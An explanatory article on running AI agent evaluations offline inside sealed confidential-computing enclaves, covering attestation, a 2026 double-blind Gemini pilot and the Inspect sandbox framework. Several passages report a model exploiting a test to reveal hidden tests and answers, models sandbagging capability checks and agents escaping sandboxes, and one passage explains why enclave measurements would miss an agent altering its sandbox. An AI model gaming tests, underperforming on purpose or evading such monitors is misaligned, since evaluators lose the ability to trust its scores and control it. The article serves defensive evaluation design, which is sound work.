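# Running agent evaluations offline beside a confidential AI model

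## What has to be kept secret, and why tools make it harder

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies that build models run these tests themselves and also let outside organisations run them, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. In an outside test, both sides have something to keep secret. The company that owns the model (the model owner) will not hand over the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model. The outside organisation (the evaluator) does not want the model owner to see the test, because the owner could then train the model on it. One proposed solution is to put the model and the test inside sealed hardware that is cut off from the internet and that neither party can look into, and to release only the result.

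A pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August has already run confidential question-and-answer benchmarks this way. Testing a model as an agent is harder because an agent runs programs, opens websites and works through dozens of steps. The sealed system therefore has to contain a working computer and a substitute for the internet, and each step passes more of the evaluator's material into the owner's software. Nobody has published an evaluation that does all of this at once.

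### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, it outputs a structured request, for example to run a certain command, which another program has to carry out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the company's Claude models. This program, the harness, sends the first prompt, finds any tool call in the model's output, executes it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The tool environment is the shell, files, browser and websites on which the agent acts. A turn is one model output together with the tool result that answers it. The loop continues until the model produces an output without a tool call or the loop hits a limit.

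A test adds tasks, trials and a grader to this loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single problem with defined success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. Evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies from one to the next. A grader then scores the transcript (the full record of outputs, tool calls and results) or the outcome (the state in which the agent left its environment). These can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. A grader that scores the outcome needs some access to the tool environment, which limits how far the grader can be separated from that environment.

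The score depends on both the model and the harness, so the model's owner has an interest in the harness too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness, although METR used its own harness to compare cheating rates across models.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an evaluator gives an agent a private code repository that has never been on the internet and asks it to fix a bug. Over 60 turns, the agent reads files, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. It also installs two software packages, looks up one page of documentation and logs in to the project's issue tracker. At the end, a grader runs hidden tests on the repaired code.

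A quiz question takes one message to the model and one back, while the 60-turn repair takes about 120 messages, which together contain the task description, much of the source code, the error messages from the evaluator's tools and the text of the website. The two installations, the lookup and the login also normally need internet access. Offline, each needs a replica (a local copy of the service or a substitute for it), and the replica for the login must include working accounts.

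### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict using four sets of information. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M. If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual, and neither party can solve it just by disclosing its own private information.

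The owner's first concern is the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The architecture, training methods, sampling procedure and details of the safeguards are also trade secrets, and the serving code, which loads the weights and answers requests, reveals much of this to anyone who can read it. The model's outputs can also reveal secrets. Evaluators want the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, since these make the statistics more precise, but earlier research had used such probabilities to work out a hidden dimension of a commercial model. Owners also hesitate to share versions without safeguards, which evaluators need to measure the upper limit of a dangerous capability.

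The evaluator needs to keep its tasks secret. If they reach the training data, a later score may measure memory rather than ability. Some tasks, such as those in cybersecurity, are also dangerous in themselves. Grading methods need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and switched the emission controls accordingly. They note that an AI developer would not need a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

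Tools add to this list. The choice of tools, the wording of their error messages and the layout of the files all show what the evaluator is looking for. The agent may also find things that nobody meant to show it. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol packing exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another task extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. This cheating greatly affected METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR was concerned with the validity of the score, but such cheating also matters for secrecy, because whatever an agent finds and prints goes back to the model as a tool result, which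 whoever runs the model can read.

The evaluator also needs some assurance that the version under test is the one customers will get, and the owner needs some assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed scope and not trying to extract the model. Today the owner can check the evaluator's conduct by watching the traffic, but doing so exposes the test.

### Testing over the owner's interface

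Today the evaluator usually runs the harness and the tool environment in a sandbox, a walled-off computer for untrusted code. The harness calls the model over the internet through the owner's API, the interface that customers' programs also use. METR had this kind of access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version that METR calls "railfree", and to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

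This protects the weights well, since they never leave the owner's servers, but the evaluator's prompts and tool results arrive there in readable form. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include API prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to have their content excluded. Anthropic requires retention for at least 30 days for its strongest models, and its *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among them. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for Fable 5.2 for their internal business applications. Anthropic retains the data for safety reasons, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* points out that some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's staff can read a retained conversation only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

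Evaluators may get better terms than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions zero data retention for outside testers "where needed", and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks that look for patterns of misuse across interactions without showing the text to staff. These commitments are serious, but they apply to text that has already reached the owner, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify them.

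Benchmark makers act as if this doubt matters. ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the competition built around the puzzles, explains that the private set is kept separate because commercial APIs have received the semi-private tasks, which creates some risk of leakage. To manage that risk, ARC Prize relies on personal and contractual relationships with the laboratories and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, but this check can only detect a leak after it has happened.

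The model's owner can also restrict which results are published. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

This kind of goodwill can be enough for a test between a developer and a non-profit that both want it to succeed, but it is a poor basis for a test between rival firms. The evaluator may build competing models, and the model's owner could benefit from seeing how the competitor measures them. A government institute with classified cyber tasks has a similar problem, particularly if the model comes from abroad. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software,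 discussed ways to audit a model that its developer does not share.

States that want to check an agreement on AI are the most demanding users. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) imagine one state proving to another that a model scores below some threshold on a test of dangerous capability. The evaluator would not see the model, the developer would not see the test, and only the result would be revealed. Petrie and colleagues concede that a model trained to deliberately underperform could defeat such a check, and that detecting this is a very difficult open problem. Keeping the tasks secret helps, because it is harder for developers to train a model to fail tasks they have never seen.

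### Enclaves and attestation

Secrecy is technically difficult because a computer normally needs the weights, input and output in readable form to run a model. Cryptographers have ways to compute on encrypted data, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the overhead at a factor of 100 to 10,000 and consider that impractical for large interactive models.

Confidential computing uses hardware instead. The processor sets aside an enclave, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, not even the operating system or the machine's administrators. It also disables the debugging functions that would let an operator watch the program run. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside it largely unchanged. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor's memory, which holds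 the model's weights during computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one arrangement in which an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the graphics processor and sends it across.

Isolation alone would not reassure a remote party, who cannot see what is running inside the enclave. Attestation lets that party check. As the machine starts, the hardware takes measurements, in effect fingerprints, of the boot process, the operating system and the program, and signs them with a key rooted in the hardware. The remote party checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the software it agreed to, and only then releases a secret to the enclave. In a two-sided test, the owner could release the key to its weights and the evaluator the key to its tasks, each after its own check.

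Everything then depends on the hardware. Someone who steals the signing key can forge an attestation, and a processor that measures a program incorrectly will attest to the wrong one. Both parties therefore have to trust the chip maker, its design and its handling of keys, as well as anyone with physical access to the machine. Two companies might accept this, but two hostile states might not, especially if the chip maker is subject to the laws of one of them. For future hardware, Petrie and colleagues therefore propose open-source, auditable security processors inside enclosures that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them.

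The second limit, which better chips would not remove, is that attestation identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. Forough and colleagues stress that the evidence is only as useful as the other party's ability to interpret it. If the serving code is secret, the evaluator receives a valid fingerprint of code it may not read, and that code could be copying prompts to a log. A plausible answer is to run the secret code inside an outer layer that both parties have read and that blocks all egress, meaning every path by which data could leave. The evaluator would then not need to know what the serving code does with a prompt, as long as the prompt cannot get out. The outer layer would also have to restrict the result, since a long enough report could leak either side's secrets.

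### Where the tools could run

Such a system has at least two compartments. The model compartment holds the weights and the serving code, and the evaluator's compartment holds the tasks and the grading. A single permitted channel, the boundary, connects them. Forough and colleagues observe that tool interfaces may lie outside the protected area even when the model is inside it, so protecting the model does not automatically protect the tools. Wherever the tools run, their results end up in the model compartment because the model has to read them, so the evaluator always has to rely on the block on egress.

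The tools could run in the model compartment, next to the model. Commercial services already do something similar. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools, which run on the provider's side, and OpenAI offers hosted containers in which a model can execute code. Running the tools beside the model would keep most of the 120 messages in the 60-turn repair from crossing the boundary, but the evaluator would have to put its repository, tools and website replica in the owner's half of the system. The owner also has reason to object, because a program written by the agent would run close to the weights, perhaps with only ordinary software isolation between them.

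Putting the tools in the evaluator's compartment is closest to present practice, except that messages cross the boundary instead of the internet. The evaluator keeps control of its tool code and can change a task without asking the owner, and the grader can inspect the final state of the repository directly. But every turn crosses the boundary twice, which adds delay and produces traffic metadata (the number, size and timing of messages). The owner might infer something about the task from this metadata even if it cannot read the messages. The agent's programs would also run beside the grader and the hidden tests, and after what METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol do, an evaluator would want strong isolation between them.

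A third compartment, for the tools alone, would keep the agent's programs away from both the weights and the grading. An agent that broke out of its shell would find the copied repository and the replicas, and little else. But the setup would be more complex, with another enclave to attest and two or three channels in place of the single boundary. The grader would have to use one of those channels to check what the agent changed. The parties would also have to agree on who writes the third compartment's software, which has access to every command the agent issues and every file the evaluator supplies.

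## The 2026 Gemini pilot: a sealed evaluation without tools

The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 is the closest anyone has come to a two-sided sealed test of a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second. Both sent private prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

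AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. AVERI encrypted and decrypted its prompts and outputs itself, and its own staff judged the outputs. The grading therefore apparently took place outside the enclave, although in the general scheme the enclave sends out only aggregate scores.

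The pilot ran on a single Google Cloud virtual machine. Intel TDX protected its main memory, and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory ran the model. Google's model server received the prompts through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. The model and the prompts therefore shared one enclave with no internal boundary. The pilot used Google Cloud's Confidential Space service, which suits this arrangement. Its launcher starts a single container (a program packaged with everything it needs) and then exits, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*.

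Trask and colleagues report no scores, number of prompts or running time. Their figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements of the pilot. The pilot is mainly evidence that organisations with real secrets were willing to put them into a shared enclave, and it provides little information about speed.

### How both sides approve the code

In a PySyft evaluation, the model owner and the evaluator first agree to run the test. The owner gathers the weights and serving (inference) code, and the evaluator its prompts and evaluation code. One party launches and pays for the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over its counterpart. Each party then connects to the enclave from its own Python session and requests an attestation, which is a signed hash of the enclave's software.

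If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can next upload a mock, which is a fake model or benchmark with the same interface as the real one. The other side downloads the mock and develops its code against it. The parties can skip this step if the interface is standard, as in basic prompting of a language model. Both sides then upload their real assets and their code, with passages blacked out if they wish. Each side reads what the other has left visible and sends its approval to the enclave. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they chose when they submitted the code.

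Trask and colleagues let each party approve passages it cannot read by limiting which functions those passages can call. Even secret inference code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are public, so disclosing them gives nothing away. A companion tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator therefore knows that no hidden line can send a prompt out of the enclave, even though it does not know how the owner combines the operations.

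The same method can hide parts of the evaluator's code from the owner, but the permitted functions must then also not leak the owner's intellectual property. This looks harder to guarantee, because plain arithmetic can encode pieces of the weights in a long list of "scores", and only a restriction on the result would catch that.

OpenMined tried an earlier version of the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave combined AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including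 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the assets, run the computation and return the result. A second account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), gives the time for running the evaluation only as "under two hours".

In 2024 both sides could read all the code, including the model's architecture, but the assets were stand-ins and needed no protection. The 2026 pilot used real assets, and the parties gave up the complete code review.

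### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The largest gap was that some of Google's inference code could be neither inspected nor checked against the allow-list. The allow-list works only if the code uses operations from open-source libraries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also depends on proprietary operations, and replacing them was too large an engineering job for the project. Google told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted the setup.

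The evaluators had no technical proof of the kind the allow-list is meant to give for the uninspected part of the code. Trask and colleagues state a general requirement that applications in an enclave have their outbound messaging removed or constrained, but they do not describe a network block in the pilot that would have worked regardless of what that code did.

A second gap is that outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system from its source code. Interpreting a measurement requires connecting it to source code, usually through a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the public source into exactly the same file and so get the same measurement. Google publishes the source and expected measurements of the Confidential Space system, and an outside party has validated the build process, but each build takes private signing keys as an input. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI,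 considers confidential computing insufficient on its own to secure a whole system and asks providers to make their entire trusted software base open to remote attestation.

Google also had too many roles in the pilot. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against the user. Here, the cloud provider also owned the model, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator relying on such a service would, in principle, have no defence against a false confirmation, which Google could issue without Intel's help. The 2024 trial was better placed in this respect because Microsoft's cloud belonged to neither party.

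Confidential Space on Intel TDX already offers a partial remedy, since it can use Intel's own attestation service as an alternative verifier. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test this arrangement. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that using Intel's service and storing the data on Amazon's cloud together remove the need for implicit trust in Google. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of Google's own model, because Intel's service compares the measurements with reference values that Google signs. Pey and colleagues list an insider who tampers with those values as a threat, since altered firmware could then pass the check.

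The pilot's procedure also has no step to verify that the uploaded weights are the version Google serves to customers. The evaluators knew which software received the weights, but they apparently relied on Google's word about which model it was. A model owner could address this by publishing a hash of the weights and having the enclave check the loaded weights against it, although someone would still have to check that the public service uses the same weights.

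### What tools would change

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. The pilot also took this form, running a fixed set of prompts through code that both sides had agreed on in advance. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says secrecy is particularly important for cybersecurity and government tests, but a serious cybersecurity test usually gives the model a computer to work on.

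In the 60-turn repair of a private code repository, the agent writes its commands during the test. PySyft requires both parties to approve all code before it runs, but neither can see these commands before the test starts. Stopping for approval at each turn would be slow and would show the owner the evaluator's test. The parties can approve only the harness, the shell and the other tools that carry out the commands. Approving the shell does little to limit what code runs, since a shell can start any program in the sandbox, including one the agent has just written.

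The allow-list has the same problem. It suits inference code because a neural network needs a fairly narrow set of numerical functions. But a software project under repair has to open files, start processes and install packages, and its tests often open network connections to other parts of the same project. A list strict enough to prevent leaks would also forbid most of what the task requires, so the protection would have to come from the block on egress.

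Each result also affects the next prompt. An evaluator with a fixed benchmark can hand over all its questions at the start, but in the repair, what the model tries at turn 13 depends on the error message at turn 12, so the harness has to keep running throughout. A leak in the owner's serving code would also expose most of the evaluator's repository in the repair, compared with only a set of questions in a test like AVERI's.

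An agent evaluation also poses more risk to the owner. AVERI received text from the model, but an agent also leaves files that a grader may need. If the tools ran beside the weights, as they would if the pilot's single container were simply extended, one of those files could carry part of the weights out. The owner would then want to restrict what the evaluator takes away, so the evaluator would want its grader to run inside the sealed system, before that restriction applies.

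Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the pilot's main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead. An agent test would lengthen the code review, because reviewers would also have to read the harness, the tools and the replicas of internet services.

### Would the enclave halt if the model changed its sandbox?

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a more capable model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the machine would halt at once. This would be very useful in a test of hacking ability, but the pilot's hardware does not work this way.

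*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the measurements are made. Each protected virtual machine has one register for launch measurements and four for runtime measurements. While the host assembles the machine, the processor's TDX module hashes the first pages of memory, which contain the virtual firmware, into the launch register in blocks of 256 bytes. The host then finalises the register, after which nothing can be added to it, so files the agent edits later do not affect its value.

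The four runtime registers start at zero, and software inside the machine can add to them. It cannot set them to a value of its choice. It submits a value, and the TDX module combines this with what the register already holds:

new register = SHA-384(old register ‖ submitted value)

SHA-384 is a hash function, and the two bars mean that one value follows the other. Because every entry changes all later results, software cannot erase an entry after making it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program extends a register by writing 48 bytes to a special file. But the registers record only what software submits, so if an agent changes its sandbox and no program measures the change, the registers stay the same.

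SEV-SNP, the AMD technology in the 2024 trial, is even more limited. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), it has a launch measurement but no comparable registers for run-time measurements.

Even a changed register would not stop anything by itself, because someone has to request a fresh report, compare it with the expected values and act on the difference. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* states that the launcher in Confidential Space fetches its default attestation token every hour. An unexpected register entry might therefore go unnoticed for most of an hour, and refusing a new token would not remove weights that the machine had already loaded.

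The order of steps in PySyft creates a further difficulty, because the parties obtain the signed hash before they upload the model, the benchmark and their code. The hash therefore covers the software that receives the uploads, but not the uploads themselves. If the harness and the sandbox were uploaded in the same way, the original hash would not cover the weights, the harness or the sandbox, which are the three items in the speculation. Trask and colleagues in effect concede the general point earlier in their paper, when they warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave has disclosed its hash.

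In Confidential Space, Google Cloud relies on measurement before attestation and on a hardened operating system afterwards, with remote login disabled and the system partitions made read-only. An integrity check covers those partitions, so the system can detect a modified block when it reads one. An agent's files would normally be elsewhere, on the writable partition or in a file system held in memory. The writable partition's encryption and integrity protection guard against an outsider who tampers with the disk, but they are not meant to stop a program inside the machine from writing to it.

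Engineers could add the missing parts: a monitor that keeps measuring files, a verifier that keeps checking, and a switch that stops the machine. But ordinary tool use would trigger the switch. In the repair, a strict monitor would end the test at the first useful edit.

Something similar already happens on ordinary servers. *PRA-TLS* (2026) recounts experiments by Ruffin and colleagues with Keylime, an open-source system that continuously checks file measurements from the Linux kernel. Unexpected operating system updates made the checks fail even though nobody had attacked the machine. The researchers also found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade detection. Policies that the system generates as it runs reduce both problems, but a server's updates are far easier to predict than the commands of an agent solving an unfamiliar task.

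A better design would separate the parts that must stay fixed from those that may change. The weights, the serving code, the harness and the grader have no reason to change during a test, so they could sit in compartments that the agent's programs cannot write to, and their owners could have them measured before the run. The sandbox could start from a measured image and then change freely until the evaluator discards it. If an agent tried to alter its harness, the attempt would be blocked rather than trigger an alarm, and the evaluator could log it as a finding.

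*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes including a fixed set of tools in the enclave's initial measurement, which would show that nobody had tampered with them and that the agent had no others. This would be informative for a calculator or a search function, but for a shell it would confirm only which shell the agent had, not what the agent did with it.

Other researchers want to attest to the run itself. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures each run's input, policy and result as well as the software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further with AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. In a sealed evaluation, someone would have to write those limits without revealing the task to the model's owner, and make them loose enough to allow solutions the evaluator had not thought of.

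### A proposal for looking inside the model

Some evaluators want access to a model's internal computations as well as its prompts and answers, because the computations can reveal a hidden capability, or dangerous knowledge that developers removed only superficially, when the answers do not. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines confidential computing with two more layers. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give the evaluator signals from inside the model without the raw weights. A governed egress pipeline would limit how much of this information can leave, and so how much of the model an evaluator could reconstruct. The proposal also describes three ways to deploy the system, each of which distributes trust differently. This might help with the pilot's problem of one company having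 several roles.

According to the proposal, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still needs to be implemented and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a partial build of a similar design, which gives some idea of how much confidential mode slows the work. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain built it on the platform of Tinfoil, the company that published the paper. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors in confidential mode, with a tool that copies out the model's internal activations. Confidential mode added 33 to 38% to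 the running time, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use.

The extra time comes mostly from communication between the main processor and the graphics processor, which confidential mode has to encrypt. Normally, the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token (a word or part of a word) after a single instruction. The inspection tool has to intervene at each layer, so it switches the recording off, and the main processor sends hundreds of separate instructions instead. In one test without confidential mode, switching the recording off raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds. With both the inspection tool and confidential mode, the time was 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better design to recover some of this time by switching the recording off only for the layers under inspection.

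The experiment shows that an enclave can hold a far larger model than fits on a single H100, and Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls. For an agent test, governed egress is probably the most useful idea in the ICML proposal, since transcripts and files would need limits just as activations do. The proposal does not include a shell, a browser or replicas of internet services, so an evaluator who wanted to watch a model's activations while it repaired a repository would have to build them separately.

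## Inspect: running the tools apart from the model

The shell, sandbox and harness that the pilot lacked already exist as open-source software. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations of language models. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research gave up its in-house framework after a three-month trial. An evaluator who wants to put an agent test into sealed hardware would probably start with Inspect, and may already have tasks written for it.

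Inspect suits this purpose because it keeps the model and the tools in different places. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, while the model runs in a third place. UK AISI chose this design to stop an agent with a shell from damaging the institute's own systems. A sealed evaluation would use the same separation to help keep the test secret from the model's owner, though separation alone does not hide it.

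### Three sandboxes and three axes

Inspect separates a tool's code from the place where the tool does its work. The shell tool's code, for example, runs in Inspect's main process, but it calls a function named exec() to run each command in a sandbox and return the output. Two more functions write and read files in the sandbox. All sandboxes offer the same functions, so an evaluator can largely swap one kind for another without rewriting the tools. Each attempt at a task gets its own sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*.

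UK AISI's toolkit covers three kinds of sandbox. Docker runs containers that share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Kubernetes manages containers across a cluster of machines and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox runs full virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and UK AISI intends it for high-risk tests. Docker would be the easiest to move into an enclave, since containers can run inside a single confidential virtual machine. A Kubernetes cluster spread over several machines would need several enclaves that trust one another. UK AISI also cautions in *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* that other organisations may have to adapt the plugin, which it designed around its own infrastructure. Proxmox would mean running virtual machines inside a virtual machine, which the confidential hardware would have to support. The parties could also run the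 tools on a separate protected machine.

The toolkit classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the agent from breaking out of the sandbox into the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can reach.

In the 60-turn repair, the evaluator can do little on the tooling axis because the agent needs a shell. Host isolation matters more, since the harness and the hidden tests would run on the same machine. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container, and in March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of whether agents can escape their containers. The evaluator can strengthen the container without a full virtual machine by using gVisor, a software layer between the container and the kernel.

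Network isolation is easy to lose in this task. If the evaluator supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off completely. But the repair also needs an issue tracker, so the evaluator has to write a configuration with two services. That file replaces the generated one, including its network block, and Docker then allows outbound internet access by default. To prevent this, the evaluator has to specify an internal network, on which the services can reach only each other. If the evaluator forgets, a sealed system's outer block on outbound traffic would still keep the containers off the internet.

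### Fitting Inspect into two compartments

The server that runs the model belongs in the model compartment, and the Inspect process and the sandbox fit in the evaluator's. Inspect connects to a model through a component called a provider. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists providers for the large companies' APIs, for programs that run a model locally, such as vLLM and SGLang, and for any server that imitates OpenAI's API. The evaluator could therefore replace an internet address with the address of the boundary and leave its tasks unchanged. Users can also write their own provider for a server with an unusual interface. Nobody has published a run of Inspect across two enclaves, but the change to Inspect's side looks small.

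METR's platform, Hawk, uses this division. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted "runner", which contains the Inspect process and makes all calls to the model, and an untrusted sandbox, which has neither the model's address nor a key to it. Hawk can also keep hidden tests in a separate container with no network connection. The runner reaches that container through Kubernetes' control interface, so it can score the work while the agent has no network path to the tests. This partly addresses the concern about running the agent's programs beside the grader. The separation is only as strong as the container, though, and by default many Hawk containers share a kernel.

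Hawk's runner has open internet access because it needs the model gateway and installs packages. Inspect's network setting covers only processes inside the container and leaves the harness, custom tools and web search online. A sealed evaluation would have to cut off the harness as well. The model compartment must also be offline, because a serving program that can fetch remote content would defeat an offline sandbox. vLLM's *Security* tells operators to restrict the domains from which the server may load media and to isolate its network.

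### One turn, message by message

Suppose the agent has just edited a function that handles dates, and turn 13 is about to begin. Inspect, in the evaluator's compartment, sends the server a request containing the whole conversation so far: the task, the model's 12 earlier outputs and the 12 tool results. The request also lists each available tool's name, description and permitted parameters. By default, UK AISI's Inspect stores no messages on the server when it uses OpenAI's current API, so each request must repeat the whole conversation. If every turn adds 4 kilobytes, the 60th request is about 240 kilobytes long, and all 60 total about 7.3 megabytes.

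In the model compartment, the serving program uses a chat template to arrange the request into one long text. The template marks where each message starts and where the tool definitions go. The model continues the text, and its output includes a command to run the test suite, written in the notation it learned in training. A parser extracts the command and turns it into a structured tool call. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than 20 parsers because some model families write their calls as JSON (a common data format), others as Python lists, and others between XML tags.

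The parser has to stay with the owner, since the notation and the template are part of the owner's design. According to vLLM, chat templates can contain sensitive implementation details. But the parser also matters to the evaluator, because a faulty one lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. In vLLM's automatic mode, the arguments may occasionally be malformed unless the tool's definition turns on strict checking. NVIDIA's *Tool-Calling Reliability for Local Inference* describes a worse failure, in which the server leaves the call inside ordinary text and the agent program cannot run the tool. The parties could catch such faults by running a harmless task before they seal the system, for instance when they exchange mocks in a procedure like PySyft's.

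The response that crosses the boundary is short, containing the name of the shell tool, the command and any text the model wrote alongside. It may also contain the model's reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts because it does not intend customers to read it. Inspect handles the encrypted block without decrypting it. In a sealed test, the owner could also encrypt its model's reasoning, though an evaluator looking for deception or deliberate underperformance would want to read it.

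Inspect now looks up the tool and passes the command to the container that holds the repository, where the tests run. If the tests print a lot, the Docker sandbox keeps only the last 10 megabytes of each output stream, and Inspect by default trims a tool result to 16 kilobytes before passing it to the model. If a command times out, the model can receive the error and try something else, but if Inspect loses its connection to the container, the attempt fails and the model receives no error. Otherwise, Inspect appends the result to the conversation, and the result crosses the boundary as the newest part of the request for turn 14.

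After the turn, the evaluator's compartment holds the log, the edited repository and the hidden tests. The model compartment does not have to keep anything, because the next request resends the conversation. In practice, servers cache intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text again. Anthropic's API normally keeps this cache for five minutes, and Inspect switches to an hour when slow tools cause longer gaps between requests. In the sealed system, the evaluator's source code would therefore stay in the model compartment in processed form, and the enclave would have to erase it and any server logs at the end.

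The conversation can also reveal more than the task. UK AISI found that a sandboxed agent could identify the institute from its environment.

### The evaluator's harness or the owner's

In the setups described so far, the evaluator has used its own harness. An evaluator that uses the same harness for every model, as METR did when it measured how often models cheat, can compare the models more fairly. The evaluator also decides when to stop the agent, how much output to trim and what to log.

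The owner may object that this understates what its model can do. Companies develop agent programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code alongside their models, and a model may work better with the tools and instructions used in its training. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator also wants the model to perform at its best, because a poorly designed harness could make a dangerous model look safe.

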